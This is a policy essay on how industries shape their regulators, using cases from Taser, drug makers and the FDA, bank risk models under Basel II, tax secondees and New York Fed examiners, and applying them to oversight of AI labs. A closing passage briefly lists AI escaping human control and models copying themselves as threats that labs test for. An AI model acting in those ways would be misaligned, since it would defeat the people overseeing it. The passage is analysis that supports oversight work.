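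Taser International, a maker of electric stun weapons now called Axon, promoted a diagnosis called "excited delirium" to police and to medical examiners, the officials who determine why someone died. The diagnosis describes a person, often on stimulant drugs, who becomes extremely agitated and overheated and then suddenly dies. Police learned to treat signs such as unusual strength as a medical emergency. Taser had an interest in the diagnosis because it offered an explanation for deaths in custody that didn't involve its weapons.

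Medical examiners recorded excited delirium as a cause of death. The legal scholar Osagie Obasogie found news reports linking it to 166 deaths in police custody between 2010 and 2020. The American Medical Association rejected the diagnosis in 2021. In 2023 the National Association of Medical Examiners stopped endorsing it, and the American College of Emergency Physicians withdrew a 2009 paper supporting it.

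The medical bodies' reversal is documented, but Taser's effect on what examiners wrote is again inferred. Two Miami doctors had described excited delirium in 1985, before the company took it up, so examiners could have learned about it from colleagues or medical journals. Some may also have feared being sued. In 2008 an Ohio judge sided with Taser in a lawsuit and ordered a county medical examiner to remove references to the weapon from her findings on three deaths. Examiners elsewhere who read about that case had a reason to prefer another explanation, even if they had never seen the company's teaching materials.

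The case is still more worrying than Manne's in one respect. A judge who applies a contested economic theory learned on a course has to defend it in a published opinion, and the losing side can appeal. When a medical examiner records a doubtful cause of death, the family may not have the money or expertise to challenge it, and the death can then count as further evidence that the condition is real. An AI regulator who learned to blame a certain kind of failure on user error could create the same problem, because the incident records would then make the product look safe.

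## What happened when drug companies taught doctors and regulators?

Prescriptions are recorded, so researchers can compare what doctors prescribe with how much contact they have had with drug companies. The companies spent about $57.5 billion on promotion in the US in 2004, nearly a quarter of their revenue, according to *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost of Physicians' Prescribing* (Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues, 2010). Some have also paid for guidance that a federation of medical regulators wrote, and for meetings where regulators discussed how to test painkillers.

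### What doctors prescribed afterwards

Spurling and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of doctors who had received information from drug companies through sales visits, sponsored meetings, advertisements or letters. In the 51 studies that measured how often doctors prescribed a drug, doctors with more exposure either prescribed it more or showed no clear difference. Ten studies measured the quality of prescribing and eight measured its cost. With one exception in each group, more exposure was associated with worse or more expensive prescribing, or there was no detectable difference.

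Researchers have studied sales visits the most. Of 29 studies, 17 found only increases in prescribing of the promoted drug, none found a decrease, and the rest had mixed or unclear results. One study found that doctors with expensive prescribing habits had about three times the odds of seeing a sales representative at least once a week. In a very small Australian study, seven family doctors cut back on visits and promotional material, and the odds that they prescribed a generic drug roughly doubled.

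Sponsored meetings are closer to the courses that AI companies run. Five of the eight studies found that doctors who attended them prescribed more of the sponsor's drugs. In one, prescriptions rose from 81 to 272 for one drug and from 34 to 87 for another after a sponsored meeting. In another, prescriptions of the sponsor's drug rose by 6% to 19% in the six months after each of three courses. Neither study had a control group, so some of the increase might have happened anyway.

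A study of 75 junior hospital doctors shows how one lesson can make decisions both better and worse. Of these doctors, 22 had attended a sponsored talk about Lyme disease by an academic who was also a drug company executive. When researchers described a patient whose Lyme disease had affected the heart, those who had attended were much more likely to choose the sponsor's drug, which was the right treatment. For a mild case, which called for an oral antibiotic, none of them chose an appropriate one, compared with 21% of the doctors who hadn't attended. The talk may have taught doctors when the drug was needed but also made them want to use it when it wasn't.

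Most of these studies can't show that the companies caused the change, because representatives may choose to visit doctors who already prescribe a lot of a drug. One study of antibiotics partly avoids this problem because it followed prescribing as promotion stopped and started. Use of one antibiotic fell by 28% when representatives stopped promoting it, then rose by 10% when they began again. Use of two others rose by between 15% and 28% in periods of promotion. Doctors' preferences are unlikely to have changed on the same schedule for other reasons.

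The only two randomised trials in the review found no noticeable effect on prescribing compared with controls. But the visits they tested were unusual, because company representatives were delivering another institution's message. In Britain, a local health authority instructed representatives to encourage 40 family doctors to switch to a cheaper stomach drug. In Canada, a university trained representatives to teach better use of antibiotics for ear infections, in a trial with about 1,200 doctors. Perhaps a single visit does little, and companies get results by combining visits with meetings, advertisements and other promotion. If so, a government can't assume that a company will teach a public-interest lesson as effectively as it sells a product.

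Studies of payments to doctors have had more consistent results than studies of teaching. *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 studies containing 101 analyses. In 89 of the analyses, doctors who received payments prescribed more of the company's drugs, prescribed more branded drugs or had higher prescribing costs. Twenty-five studies found that larger or more frequent payments were associated with larger differences. However, 21 of the 36 studies had a serious risk of bias. According to *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, these payments are mostly for meals, travel, speaking and consulting, and several studies designed to separate cause from correlation suggest that they change prescribing. According to the same paper,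 most research looked at doctors switching between equally good drugs, which wastes money but may not harm patients.

### Do the findings about doctors apply to regulators?

A drug company makes a sale when it persuades a doctor to choose its product, but most regulators don't buy the products they regulate. They also make fewer decisions than doctors, usually with colleagues, and often have to give written reasons. So a 25% rise in prescriptions after a company's visits is no basis for estimating how many investigations an AI regulator would drop after a company's course. The findings apply most directly to procurement officers, who do choose products.

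Doctors who help choose the drugs their hospital keeps in stock are a closer match for officials, because their choices affect colleagues' patients as well as their own. In one of the studies Spurling and colleagues reviewed, researchers compared 40 doctors who had asked their hospital to add a drug with 80 who hadn't. Those who had met the drug maker's representatives had 3.4 times the odds of making a request. Some may have liked the drug before they agreed to a meeting.

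Two other findings probably apply, at least roughly, to regulators. Doctors have years of scientific training, and some told researchers that promotion influenced their colleagues but not themselves, so expertise and confidence don't seem to offer much protection. Face-to-face contact was also more strongly linked to prescribing than advertisements and letters were. If officials respond similarly, a two-day workshop should worry an agency more than a recorded webinar.

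### Opioid makers and the medical boards

US doctors need a licence from a state medical board, which can discipline them for careless prescribing. The Federation of State Medical Boards, a non-profit, represents these boards and writes model policies they can adopt. In 2012 Baucus and Grassley, two senators investigating the opioid industry, asked about the Federation's links with companies that made the painkillers. They cited press reports that the Federation had used the companies' money to distribute more than 160,000 copies of a book on prescribing.

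In its reply, the Federation of State Medical Boards (2012) listed every payment from opioid makers since 1997. The payments totaled $1.96 million, or 0.81% of its revenue.

| What the payments were for | Companies | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the guidelines on pain treatment, educating boards about them and surveying the boards' attitudes | Purdue | 2004–05 | $538,895 |
| Producing the book *Responsible Opioid Prescribing* | Endo, Purdue, Abbott | 2006 | $120,000 |
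| Distributing the book to state boards | Alpharma, Endo, Cephalon, Purdue, King, Mallinckrodt | 2007–10 | $825,000 |
| Planned courses for doctors, linked to new FDA safety rules for opioids | Endo, Covidien | 2011 | $210,000 |
| Other, including bulk purchases, a conference session and work on illegal internet pharmacies | Purdue, Pfizer and others | 2000–11 | $270,363 |

The Federation took its basic position before opioid makers began funding it in July 2000. It adopted its first guidelines on pain in 1998 with a grant from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity. The guidelines aimed to get more patients adequate pain relief and to prevent improper prescribing. They told doctors to examine patients thoroughly, write a treatment plan, discuss the risks and review progress.

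Purdue, which made the opioid OxyContin, then paid for the update. The Federation issued the revised version as a model policy in 2004. Four of Purdue's five payments arrived that November or later, so much of the money probably went to educating the boards. The Federation held regional workshops for board members and staff, which aimed in part to create rules that support "accessible and appropriate pain care" and to teach boards to tell criminal or negligent prescribing from acceptable practice. Boards needed some of this oversight training, since an investigator who can't make that distinction might punish a good pain specialist. But Purdue stood to gain if boards became slower to discipline doctors who prescribed a lot of opioids.

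The grant also covered surveys to measure changes in the boards' "knowledge and attitudes", so Purdue was helping to pay for a test of whether the teaching had changed regulators' minds. Those surveys could be some of the best evidence on company-funded training of officials, but the Federation's letter to the senators doesn't include the results.

The boards used their official powers to spread the book. By 2012, state-level bodies had distributed 163,131 copies, including 42,366 in Michigan. Virginia's board sent a copy to every doctor it licensed. North Carolina's gave it to doctors who had shown gaps in their knowledge of prescribing, and Iowa's offered it free to doctors who had to complete training on chronic pain to renew their licences. In 2009 a group that included state attorneys general and federal drug enforcement officials recommended that every state board adopt the model policy.

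The Federation told the senators that the book's funders "had no input or influence on its content". It said a leading expert in pain medicine had written the book, an advisory board of medical and policy experts had reviewed it, and charities had also contributed. It argued that its materials never promoted opioids and only told doctors who chose to prescribe them how to do so safely. Maine's attorney general praised the book for its emphasis on documenting whether patients' lives improved.

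The denial may well be true, because a company that likes an author's views doesn't need to edit the book. This resembles Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying, in which companies help their allies do more of what those allies already wanted to do. The 0.81% figure is less reassuring, because it compares the payments with all of the Federation's income over 15 years. Company grants for the book came to $945,000, more than three times the roughly $280,000 it earned in sales and royalties. Without that money, far fewer doctors would probably have received a copy from their regulator.

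There is good evidence that opioid makers increased the reach of the guidance. But the payments don't show that the companies changed its wording, that boards disciplined fewer doctors, or that doctors who read the book prescribed more opioids. Those effects would be hard to isolate because boards and doctors heard similar messages elsewhere. Mulvihill's *Senate report* describes a congressional finding that the opioid industry had given $65 million since 1997 to non-profits that advocated treating pain with medication.

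The Federation changed its guidance as deaths from prescription painkillers rose. In March 2012 it began revising the model policy with a federal agency for addiction and mental health. The next month it published a second edition of the book, which the same agency partly funded. This edition had new data on addiction and a renewed warning that opioids are potentially dangerous. Both changes came before the senators wrote, although the press had already criticised the Federation by then. The Federation of State Medical Boards (2019) later told the Senate that 81% of the boards that replied to its 2018 survey named efforts to curb opioid abuse as a top concern. This evidence doesn't show whether the boards would have acted sooner without the industry's money.

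### Paying to discuss how to test painkillers

In 2002 Dennis Turk, a professor at the University of Washington, and Robert Dworkin, a professor at the University of Rochester, began holding private meetings on how to run trials of pain drugs. They called the group IMMPACT. Officials from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug can go on sale in the US, attended along with academics and drug companies. The Washington Post's *Big drug firms paid for access to FDA painkiller meetings, e-mails say* (2013) drew on hundreds of emails that a lawyer had obtained from Turk's university.

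The Post reported that companies paid up to $25,000 to attend a meeting, while the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel reported fees of up to $35,000. According to Patrick Malone Law, a firm that summarised the Post's reporting, each meeting had 30 or 40 people, up to 14 of them from drug companies, and only the companies paid. FDA officials who regulated painkillers sat on the group's steering committee and wrote papers with company employees.

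In a 2003 email to Turk, which WORLD's *Pills and bills* quotes, Dworkin wrote that the companies were getting "a huge amount for very little money" and listed "impact on FDA thinking" among the benefits. An official from the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, worried that the meetings might look like a "pay to play process".

The organisers said they wanted to help everybody design better trials, and the group published the presentations on its website. Dworkin told the Post that a meeting could cost up to $150,000 and that it was hard to set a price without knowing how many sponsors would come, according to Drug Shortage Report (2013), a blog that reproduced part of the story. But if 14 companies had each paid $25,000, the fees would have come to $350,000. CBS News reported that the professors collected as much as $50,000 each, which went towards research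 accounts, assistants and expenses.

The FDA replied that it was "unaware of any improprieties" and that its officials had gained nothing financially from taking part. Two of those officials later became consultants to drug companies. A leading FDA official had earlier called the group "an essential collaborative effort".

Companies often pay to attend events with FDA staff. For example, one medical device conference charged up to $2,595 (Gaffney, 2013, *In 'Pay-for-Access' Story, Could FDA Be Experiencing its First Scandal of 2013?*). IMMPACT, by contrast, charged about ten times as much for a small, closed meeting, where officials and companies also worked on recommendations about trial methods.

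Critics focused on a trial design called enriched enrolment. In a common version, every patient first takes the drug, and those who can't tolerate it or get no relief drop out. Researchers then randomly assign the rest to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency doctors, relayed an allegation that the FDA accepted this design because of the meetings.

Suppose 500 patients in a trial start taking a drug, and 200 drop out in the first few weeks. The other 300 either stay on the drug or switch to placebo. At the end, 60% of those on the drug have good pain relief, compared with 40% of those on placebo, so the trial shows a benefit of 20 percentage points. But these 300 patients are only 60% of those who started. If the drug did nothing for the 200 who dropped out, the benefit across all 500 is 12 points.

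The design needs fewer patients, and it is useful for learning whether people who do well on a drug should keep taking it. It is less useful to a doctor deciding whether to start a new patient on the drug, because the headline result leaves out people who had side effects and stopped taking it. With opioids, patients who switch to a placebo may also go into withdrawal, which can look like the return of their pain and make the drug seem more effective.

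The group also made recommendations about safety tests. ACTTION, the public-private partnership that IMMPACT joined in 2011, lists a 2012 paper on how laboratory studies should measure an opioid's potential for abuse. Bob Rappaport, who ran the FDA division responsible for painkillers, co-wrote it. So companies and their regulator were discussing how to measure one of the main dangers of the companies' products. If an AI company and a government testing body agreed on a test in the same way, its results could all be accurate and still miss the failures it wasn't designed to detect.

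In 2014 two senators suggested that the meetings might have influenced the FDA's approval of Zohydro, a controversial opioid, and its delay in tightening controls on related drugs. One of them, Joe Manchin, said he was still waiting for a complete response from the agency (Gaffney, 2014, *FDA 'Pay-to-Play' Scandal Drags on as Senators Press Agency, Academics for Details*). The emails show that companies paid for access and that an organiser thought this access affected the regulator's thinking. They are weaker evidence that the FDA changed a decision, because it might have accepted enriched enrolment on its merits, and Dworkin had a reason to tell his co-organiser that the sponsors were happy.

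### When device makers host FDA reviewers

The FDA also sends staff to learn at companies' sites. Its Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH), which reviews products such as pacemakers and scanners, launched the Experiential Learning Program in September 2011, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. In *CDRH's Experiential Learning Program (ELP)*, the FDA describes the aim as closing gaps between reviewers' knowledge and new technology. Most visits last one or two days, and some are virtual. Up to 15 staff can attend in person.

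The FDA has more control over this programme than it had over the pain meetings. Its managers choose the training topics, then invite companies, universities, hospitals, insurers and others to propose a visit. The agency pays its own staff's travel costs and gives the hosts nothing. *Center for Devices and Radiological Health* (2018), an FDA notice inviting hosts, also required sites to have a good record of complying with regulations. This rule stops a company with a poor record from using a visit to win over its regulator, but it also means reviewers mostly see well-run sites.

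The main restriction is on the visitors, who are not there to "inspect, assess, judge, or perform a regulatory function". A company might refuse to show reviewers how it really works if every visit could turn into an inspection. But the notice doesn't explain what a reviewer who notices a safety problem should do. It also doesn't list subjects the host must avoid, such as a product that a visitor is reviewing, although general ethics rules may cover that.

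The host also drafts the agenda. The FDA's sample application, *Experiential Learning Program (ELP)*, describes a two-day visit by ten staff to a fictional company and lists the company's senior vice president for regulatory affairs as the contact. In a real company, that person would usually be responsible for getting products approved. The FDA runs a similar scheme at drug factories. According to *Do you want to host FDA Staff?*, inspectors can take part as well as reviewers.

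Jeffrey Shuren, then the head of the device centre, said that investing in training for new reviewers would make reviews better and more consistent, RAPS reported. The FDA's public descriptions of the programme give no evidence on whether the visits achieved this, or whether reviewers became more lenient towards companies that had hosted them. An outside assessment recommended that the centre better measure what staff learned from review-process training and whether their behaviour changed, according to RAPS. Until someone does this for the site visits, they are evidence of contact between a regulator and industry, but not of influence in either direction.

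FDA's *Experiential Learning Program (ELP) Areas of Interest* lists AI in medical devices as one of its 2026 topics. The agency wants to see how companies monitor and govern AI products after release, including when performance drifts, and how hospitals check the accuracy of AI software themselves. A hospital that has caught a product's mistakes could teach reviewers things that the product's maker doesn't know or would prefer to leave out.

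## What happened when banks supplied regulators with staff and risk models?

Bank regulators have relied on the industry for more than training. International rules let large banks use their own models to estimate how much they could lose, and some American examiners work full-time inside the banks they supervise. In Britain, accountancy firms have lent the Treasury staff to advise on tax law. The evidence is strongest for the models, because researchers can check the banks' predictions against their borrowers' later behavior.

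### J.P. Morgan's free risk model

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks usually prefer to hold less of it than regulators want. To decide how much a bank needs, a regulator has to know how much the bank might lose.

One common measure is value at risk, the loss that a bank should exceed only on a small, stated share of days. Suppose a bank holds $100 million of shares, their daily returns follow a bell curve, and the standard deviation of those returns is 1%. On a bell curve, only one day in 100 brings a loss of more than 2.33 standard deviations, so the bank's one-day value at risk at the 99% level is

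2.33 × 1% × $100 million = $2.33 million.

The bank can expect to lose more than $2.33 million on about one trading day in 100. The figure doesn't show whether the bank would lose $3 million or $50 million on that day. It also depends on the 1% daily volatility, which someone has to estimate from past prices. An estimate of 0.5%, based on prices from a calm year, would halve the value at risk without making the shares any safer.

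In 1994 J.P. Morgan released RiskMetrics, its method for calculating value at risk, free of charge. Two years later the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, accepted banks' own models as a basis for setting capital against trading losses. The free release of RiskMetrics may have made value at risk more familiar to supervisors.

RiskMetrics came before the rule, but that is weak evidence that it led to the rule. The Committee accepted banks' own models in general, not J.P. Morgan's in particular. Large banks also had a reason to want this even without RiskMetrics, because a good model could reduce the capital they had to hold. To show that RiskMetrics made the difference, one would need evidence that Committee members changed their minds because of it, rather than because of bank lobbying or problems with the older rules.

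### What banks predicted and how many borrowers defaulted

The Basel Committee later let banks use their own models for ordinary loans too. Its first agreement, in 1988, put every loan into one of a few broad categories, each with a fixed capital charge. A bank needed the same capital to lend to either of two companies in the same category, even if one was much more likely to go bankrupt, so it could earn more by lending to the riskier one.

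Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to fix this. A bank could keep a standard approach much like the old one, or use the internal ratings-based approach and estimate the probability that each borrower will default within a year. The higher the estimate, the more capital the bank needs. This makes sense if banks estimate honestly, because a bank knows its borrowers better than a regulator does.

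*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested the estimates with German data on business loans, mostly from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data chose the new approach, but they made about half of the loans. Before a bank could use a model under this approach, it had to show supervisors that it had already used the model for at least three years. It then had to check the model against actual defaults every year.

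Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, partly because they didn't have enough staff to examine them all at once. For several years, then, a bank's own estimates affected the capital charge on some of its loans but not on others. The bank reported a probability of default for both groups. The table compares the two groups at the 45 banks.

| Average | Loans where the bank's estimate set the capital | Loans where it did not |
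|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |

The risk weight is the share of a loan that counts when regulators calculate the capital requirement. Under the basic Basel minimum of 8% of the weighted amount, a bank must hold about €493,000 in capital against a €10 million loan at the average weight in the right-hand column, and €392,000 at the average in the left. Regulators had meant the new approach to require slightly less capital, to compensate banks for the cost of adopting it. This intended reduction explains little of the difference, because the new formula would have given the loans in the right-hand column an average weight of 59%.

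These averages could mislead if the two groups contained different kinds of borrower. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that borrowed from two banks in the same year, and compared the banks' estimates of the chance that each company would default. Only one bank's estimate affected its capital, and that estimate was 22% to 29% lower. If the other bank put the chance at 0.50%, for example, this bank would typically put it at 0.36% to 0.39%.

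Behn and colleagues roughly calculated that banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%, if the rules had used actual default rates. In an earlier version of the study, they found that the banks' estimates were typically 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates.

Germany's downturn at the start of the period could explain some of this, but probably not all. Models built on data from good years predict too few defaults in bad ones, but these estimates stayed too low through the recovery. The same banks' estimates for their other loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

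### Did the banks cheat?

Several results suggest that banks lowered their risk estimates to save capital. The estimates were furthest below the truth for the safest-looking companies, where a small cut in the estimate saved the most capital. Banks that were short of capital gave lower estimates than better-funded banks for the same company in the same year. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they rated safer, so the people setting the rates seem to have known that the loans were risky.

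The error was mostly in new lending. Banks didn't lower their estimates for existing loans when the new approach began to apply to them. For loans made in the year after the reform, the estimates fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than for loans made the year before. Behn and colleagues say their findings are not about outright fraud. A loan officer who hears a worrying rumour about a company, for instance, has less reason to record it if doing so will cost the bank money, and leaving it out can make the estimate too low.

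This kind of error is hard for a supervisor to catch. The approved models were better than the others at predicting which companies would default. Suppose two companies have a 1% and a 4% chance of default, and a model puts them at 0.7% and 2.8%. The model would pass any test of how well it ranks companies by risk, but it understates both risks by 30%. Some banks also had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters between them, so supervisors could not have checked everything.

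The gap between required capital and actual losses was worse under the version of the approach that let banks estimate more of the inputs, which suggests that letting them estimate fewer would have helped. Outside ratings may have helped too. The underreporting seems to have been smaller for companies that also had a rating from an outside agency, which supervisors could compare with the bank's figure. This result is tentative because only 0.1% of companies had such a rating.

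Small banks mostly couldn't afford the new approach. The large ones that adopted it increased their lending by about 9% relative to the rest, which fits Stigler's view that an industry's bigger firms can benefit from regulation. Some of the extra lending may have helped the economy, but the study doesn't weigh that benefit against the danger of thinly funded banks. It also doesn't show that bankers changed what supervisors believed. The supervisors had agreed to rely on information from the banks that they could only partly check, which is closer to information capture than to cultural capture.

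Regulators eventually responded with the next set of rules, Basel III, which keeps the banks' models but limits how far they can reduce capital requirements. The lesson applies to any rule that lets a company measure its own risks, including rules that draw on AI companies' safety frameworks. It applies most strongly where a low estimate saves the company money and no outsider has a figure to compare it with.

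### The accountants who advised on tax law

In January 2013 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee questioned the four largest accountancy firms, Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC, about tax avoidance. The firms earned £2 billion a year from tax work in Britain and lent staff to the government to advise on tax law. "The poacher, turned gamekeeper for a time, returns to poaching," said Margaret Hodge, who chaired the committee. In its report, summarised in UK Parliament's *HMRC weak in efforts dealing with tax avoidance* (2013), the committee warned about people who advised the government and then returned to their firms to help clients use the same laws to pay less tax.

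Hodge's main example was the patent box, which taxes income from patents at a lower rate. Tax Journal's *Treasury and HMRC ask tax professionals to provide technical support* reports that, by her account, a KPMG employee was the Treasury's "lead policy adviser" on tax and innovation while it developed the scheme. He then returned to KPMG and joined a team that advised clients on the patent box. According to the New Statesman (2013), the committee also found that KPMG had produced brochures marketing the new rules as an opportunity to reduce UK tax.

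Jane McCormick, KPMG's head of tax, replied that the patent box was bringing business to Britain, as Parliament intended. This is a fair point, because a tax break achieves nothing unless companies claim it, and many need help with complicated rules. Hodge said clients were using the law to avoid tax, but her example mainly concerned what the secondee, Jonathan Bridges, did after leaving the Treasury rather than any clause he had weakened while there. Bridges denied looking for loopholes for clients to exploit, according to International Tax Review's *KPMG Treasury secondee behind UK patent box hits back at PAC criticisms*.

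McCormick said that secondees came back with "a very good grasp" of what Parliament had intended and how the rules would work in practice, which left KPMG "well placed to help our clients". So KPMG agreed with its critics that secondments gave it commercially useful knowledge, but they disagreed about whether the firm used it properly.

People also disagreed about how much the secondees influenced the law. Tax Journal's *PAC's analysis 'bears almost no resemblance to reality'* gives the firms' replies. KPMG said its secondees didn't write legislation or make policy decisions. Deloitte said its people had reported to experienced officials and had never driven a policy. Jim Harra, a senior official at HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, said that there were very few secondees and that senior officials directed them closely. A Treasury spokesperson called it "totally absurd" to suggest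 that government shouldn't work with the people its policies affect.

The committee answered that few MPs are tax experts, so Parliament depends on the technical advice that secondees help to provide. This is the stronger argument, since a person can shape a rule by explaining which options are workable, even if someone else chooses between them. But the committee didn't show that this had happened with the patent box. The officials' assurances don't settle the question either, because the officials had asked for the secondees and were defending their own decision.

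The government's shortage of experts made the help hard to refuse. The four firms had 250 specialists in transfer pricing, while HMRC had 65. Transfer prices are what parts of the same company charge each other, and they affect which country its profits appear in. Deloitte told the committee that it received no fee for seconding someone to the Office of Tax Simplification, which had fewer than six full-time staff. An office that small would also find it difficult to check everything the expert told it.

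Hodge wanted a code of conduct to ban this kind of conflict of interest. The committee formally recommended only that the Treasury make sure the code set out how firms should manage such conflicts. An AI developer's employee who returned from a year in a government copyright team would pose the same problem, even if they had behaved perfectly there.

### Examiners who work inside banks

Unlike a secondee, a resident bank examiner works in a bank's offices while the regulator pays their salary. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why the New York Fed had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra secret recordings from inside New York Fed* describes what happened.

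Beim and a team of eight senior staff interviewed dozens of employees. Their confidential report found that many people thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and so had looked for problems less aggressively. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who weakened findings until everyone could agree on them. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, but he refused.

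Examiners had practical reasons to be deferential. Those based in banks needed to get on with the people they examined, and often thought it best to avoid confrontation, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to stop banks from seducing regulators dies under Trump*. They also needed their own managers' support when a bank complained about them, and found it demoralising when they didn't get enough. CU Times' *Fed to blame for 2008 financial crisis report* (2014) reports that some of the people Beim's team interviewed blamed the deference partly on examiners' lack of seniority and training. If the interviewees were right, good training would have made examiners firmer with the banks.

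These were the opinions of people explaining a disaster after it had happened, and some may have preferred to blame the culture or their managers. The review also didn't compare resident examiners with examiners who only visited. Beim himself had seen advantages in closer contact, and in 1997 he advised the New York Fed to spend more time learning how banks made their money and to monitor them continuously instead of examining them once at the end of the year.

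The New York Fed then hired more specialists and placed them inside the biggest banks. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, which means making sure a bank follows the rules. She joined the team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011, and the New York Fed dismissed her seven months later. In that time she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations.

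Many of the recordings concern a deal from January 2012. European regulators wanted the Spanish bank Santander to hold more capital. Santander paid Goldman to take some of the shares in its Brazilian business for a few years, which reduced the capital it needed. One New York Fed employee compared this to "getting paid to watch a briefcase". Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, put the fee at $40 million and called the deal "legal but shady".

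Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to tell the New York Fed about the terms and obtain its "no objection". When the team met Goldman, an executive said the clause was only for the firm's benefit, and the officials moved on. Afterwards one examiner worried that they had pushed too hard, saying "we don't want to discourage Goldman from disclosing" similar deals. The law already required Goldman to answer the New York Fed's questions, but Goldman had volunteered this deal, and the examiner may have feared that it would volunteer less in future.

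Part of what sounds like deference on the recordings was a legal judgement that the New York Fed couldn't stop a lawful deal just because it disliked it. Its general counsel had warned Silva against claiming powers that it didn't have. Admiration for Goldman doesn't explain his caution, since he told his team that he had been "extraordinarily disappointed" by its executives' behaviour during the crisis, when they at first refused to help rescue another bank.

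Segarra's other dispute is harder to explain in that way. She concluded that Goldman had no proper policy on conflicts of interest, and in a 40-minute meeting her boss repeatedly pressed her to change her mind. "Why do you have to say there's no policy?" he asked. She offered to submit her evidence and accept being overruled, but the New York Fed dismissed her the following week. The Fed says it dismissed her entirely because of her performance, and some colleagues had complained that she was abrasive. A judge threw out her lawsuit without deciding whether her account was right. Goldman changed its conflicts policy after ProPublica published the story.

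The recordings cover one team at one bank, and the person who made them was in a dispute with her employer, but they support Beim's review on one important point. The team had access to the bank, a legal right to information and at least one examiner willing to press hard, yet it still struggled to act on what it learned.

### Can industry experience make a supervisor stricter?

The former bankers in this story were not soft on banks. Segarra had worked at Citigroup, MBNA and Société Générale, and she used what she had seen there to challenge colleagues who thought well of Goldman's compliance. Beim had been a banker in the 1980s. Silva, by contrast, had joined the New York Fed as a law clerk in 1992 and had never been an examiner before he took charge of the Goldman team. Three people are too few to establish a rule, and Segarra might have been just as forceful without her years in banking.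 But seeing how several banks handle a problem plausibly helps someone notice when another bank doesn't handle it.

The hope of a future job at a bank could also make an examiner more lenient or tougher. An examiner may avoid annoying a potential employer. But banks also need people who understand the rules, and an examiner can show that understanding by finding faults that others missed. Examiners' findings should get milder as they prepare to leave if banks reward leniency, but stay as tough or get tougher if banks reward skill.

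An agency could review the past work of examiners who leave for a bank to check whether they had gone easy on it. The Government Accountability Office found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank regulator, had no process for identifying when to review such examiners' working papers, according to Mondaq's *GAO recommends enhancements to FDIC risk supervision*. Without these reviews, the agency could miss cases of leniency, as well as evidence that most departing examiners had not favored their future employers.

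### Evaluators inside AI labs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to adopt something like resident examiners. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that each leading company give "employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent and committed Anthropic to the proposal. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some embedded evaluators, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made them one of five principles for legislation.

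Evaluators like these could learn much of what companies now keep from outside officials, including how training went. A model that behaves well in its final tests might have behaved badly earlier, and someone inside the company would be more likely to find out.

The New York Fed's experience suggests that access alone won't be enough. Its examiners worked for a public body and had legal authority to request information, yet some still worried that tough questions would make Goldman less open. Evaluators whose access depends on a company's goodwill have more reason to worry. A law guaranteeing access would remove some of that pressure, but evaluators would still see the same engineers every day and might still need their help to interpret what they found. They would also need an employer who backed them when the company complained.

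Oversight also depends on what evaluators are allowed to look for. In August 2026, two US regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, told bank examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far back they could look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). An evaluator could similarly work inside an AI lab but have no authority to investigate the problem that worried them most.

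Critics also doubt that the industry should design its own supervision. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether AI companies should police themselves, and points out that Anthropic is leading commercially and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's proposal for legislation partly answers this concern, because a law could prevent the company being examined from influencing the choice of evaluators and the terms of their access, as it can under a voluntary arrangement.

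## Have officials adopted AI companies' threat models and tests?

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, how, and how severe the harm would be. For example, a terrorist might use a chatbot to fill gaps in their knowledge of biology, then make a pathogen that kills thousands of people. The main rules for the most advanced AI systems and AI companies' own safety documents concentrate on the same three kinds of threat: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that escapes human control. Governments put these threats in writing before most of the companies did, though officials may still have taken their view of the danger from the industry. Officials have more clearly borrowed the companies' method, in which each developer sets its own limits on how dangerous a model can be.

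### From voluntary promises to law

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to test their models for help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, for hacking ability, and for the ability to copy themselves. They also agreed to test for bias and discrimination. The companies and the White House negotiated the text, so it doesn't show who first suggested each item.

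Two months later Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. In such a framework, a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do at each level of capability. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, well before its models came close to the most dangerous levels, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

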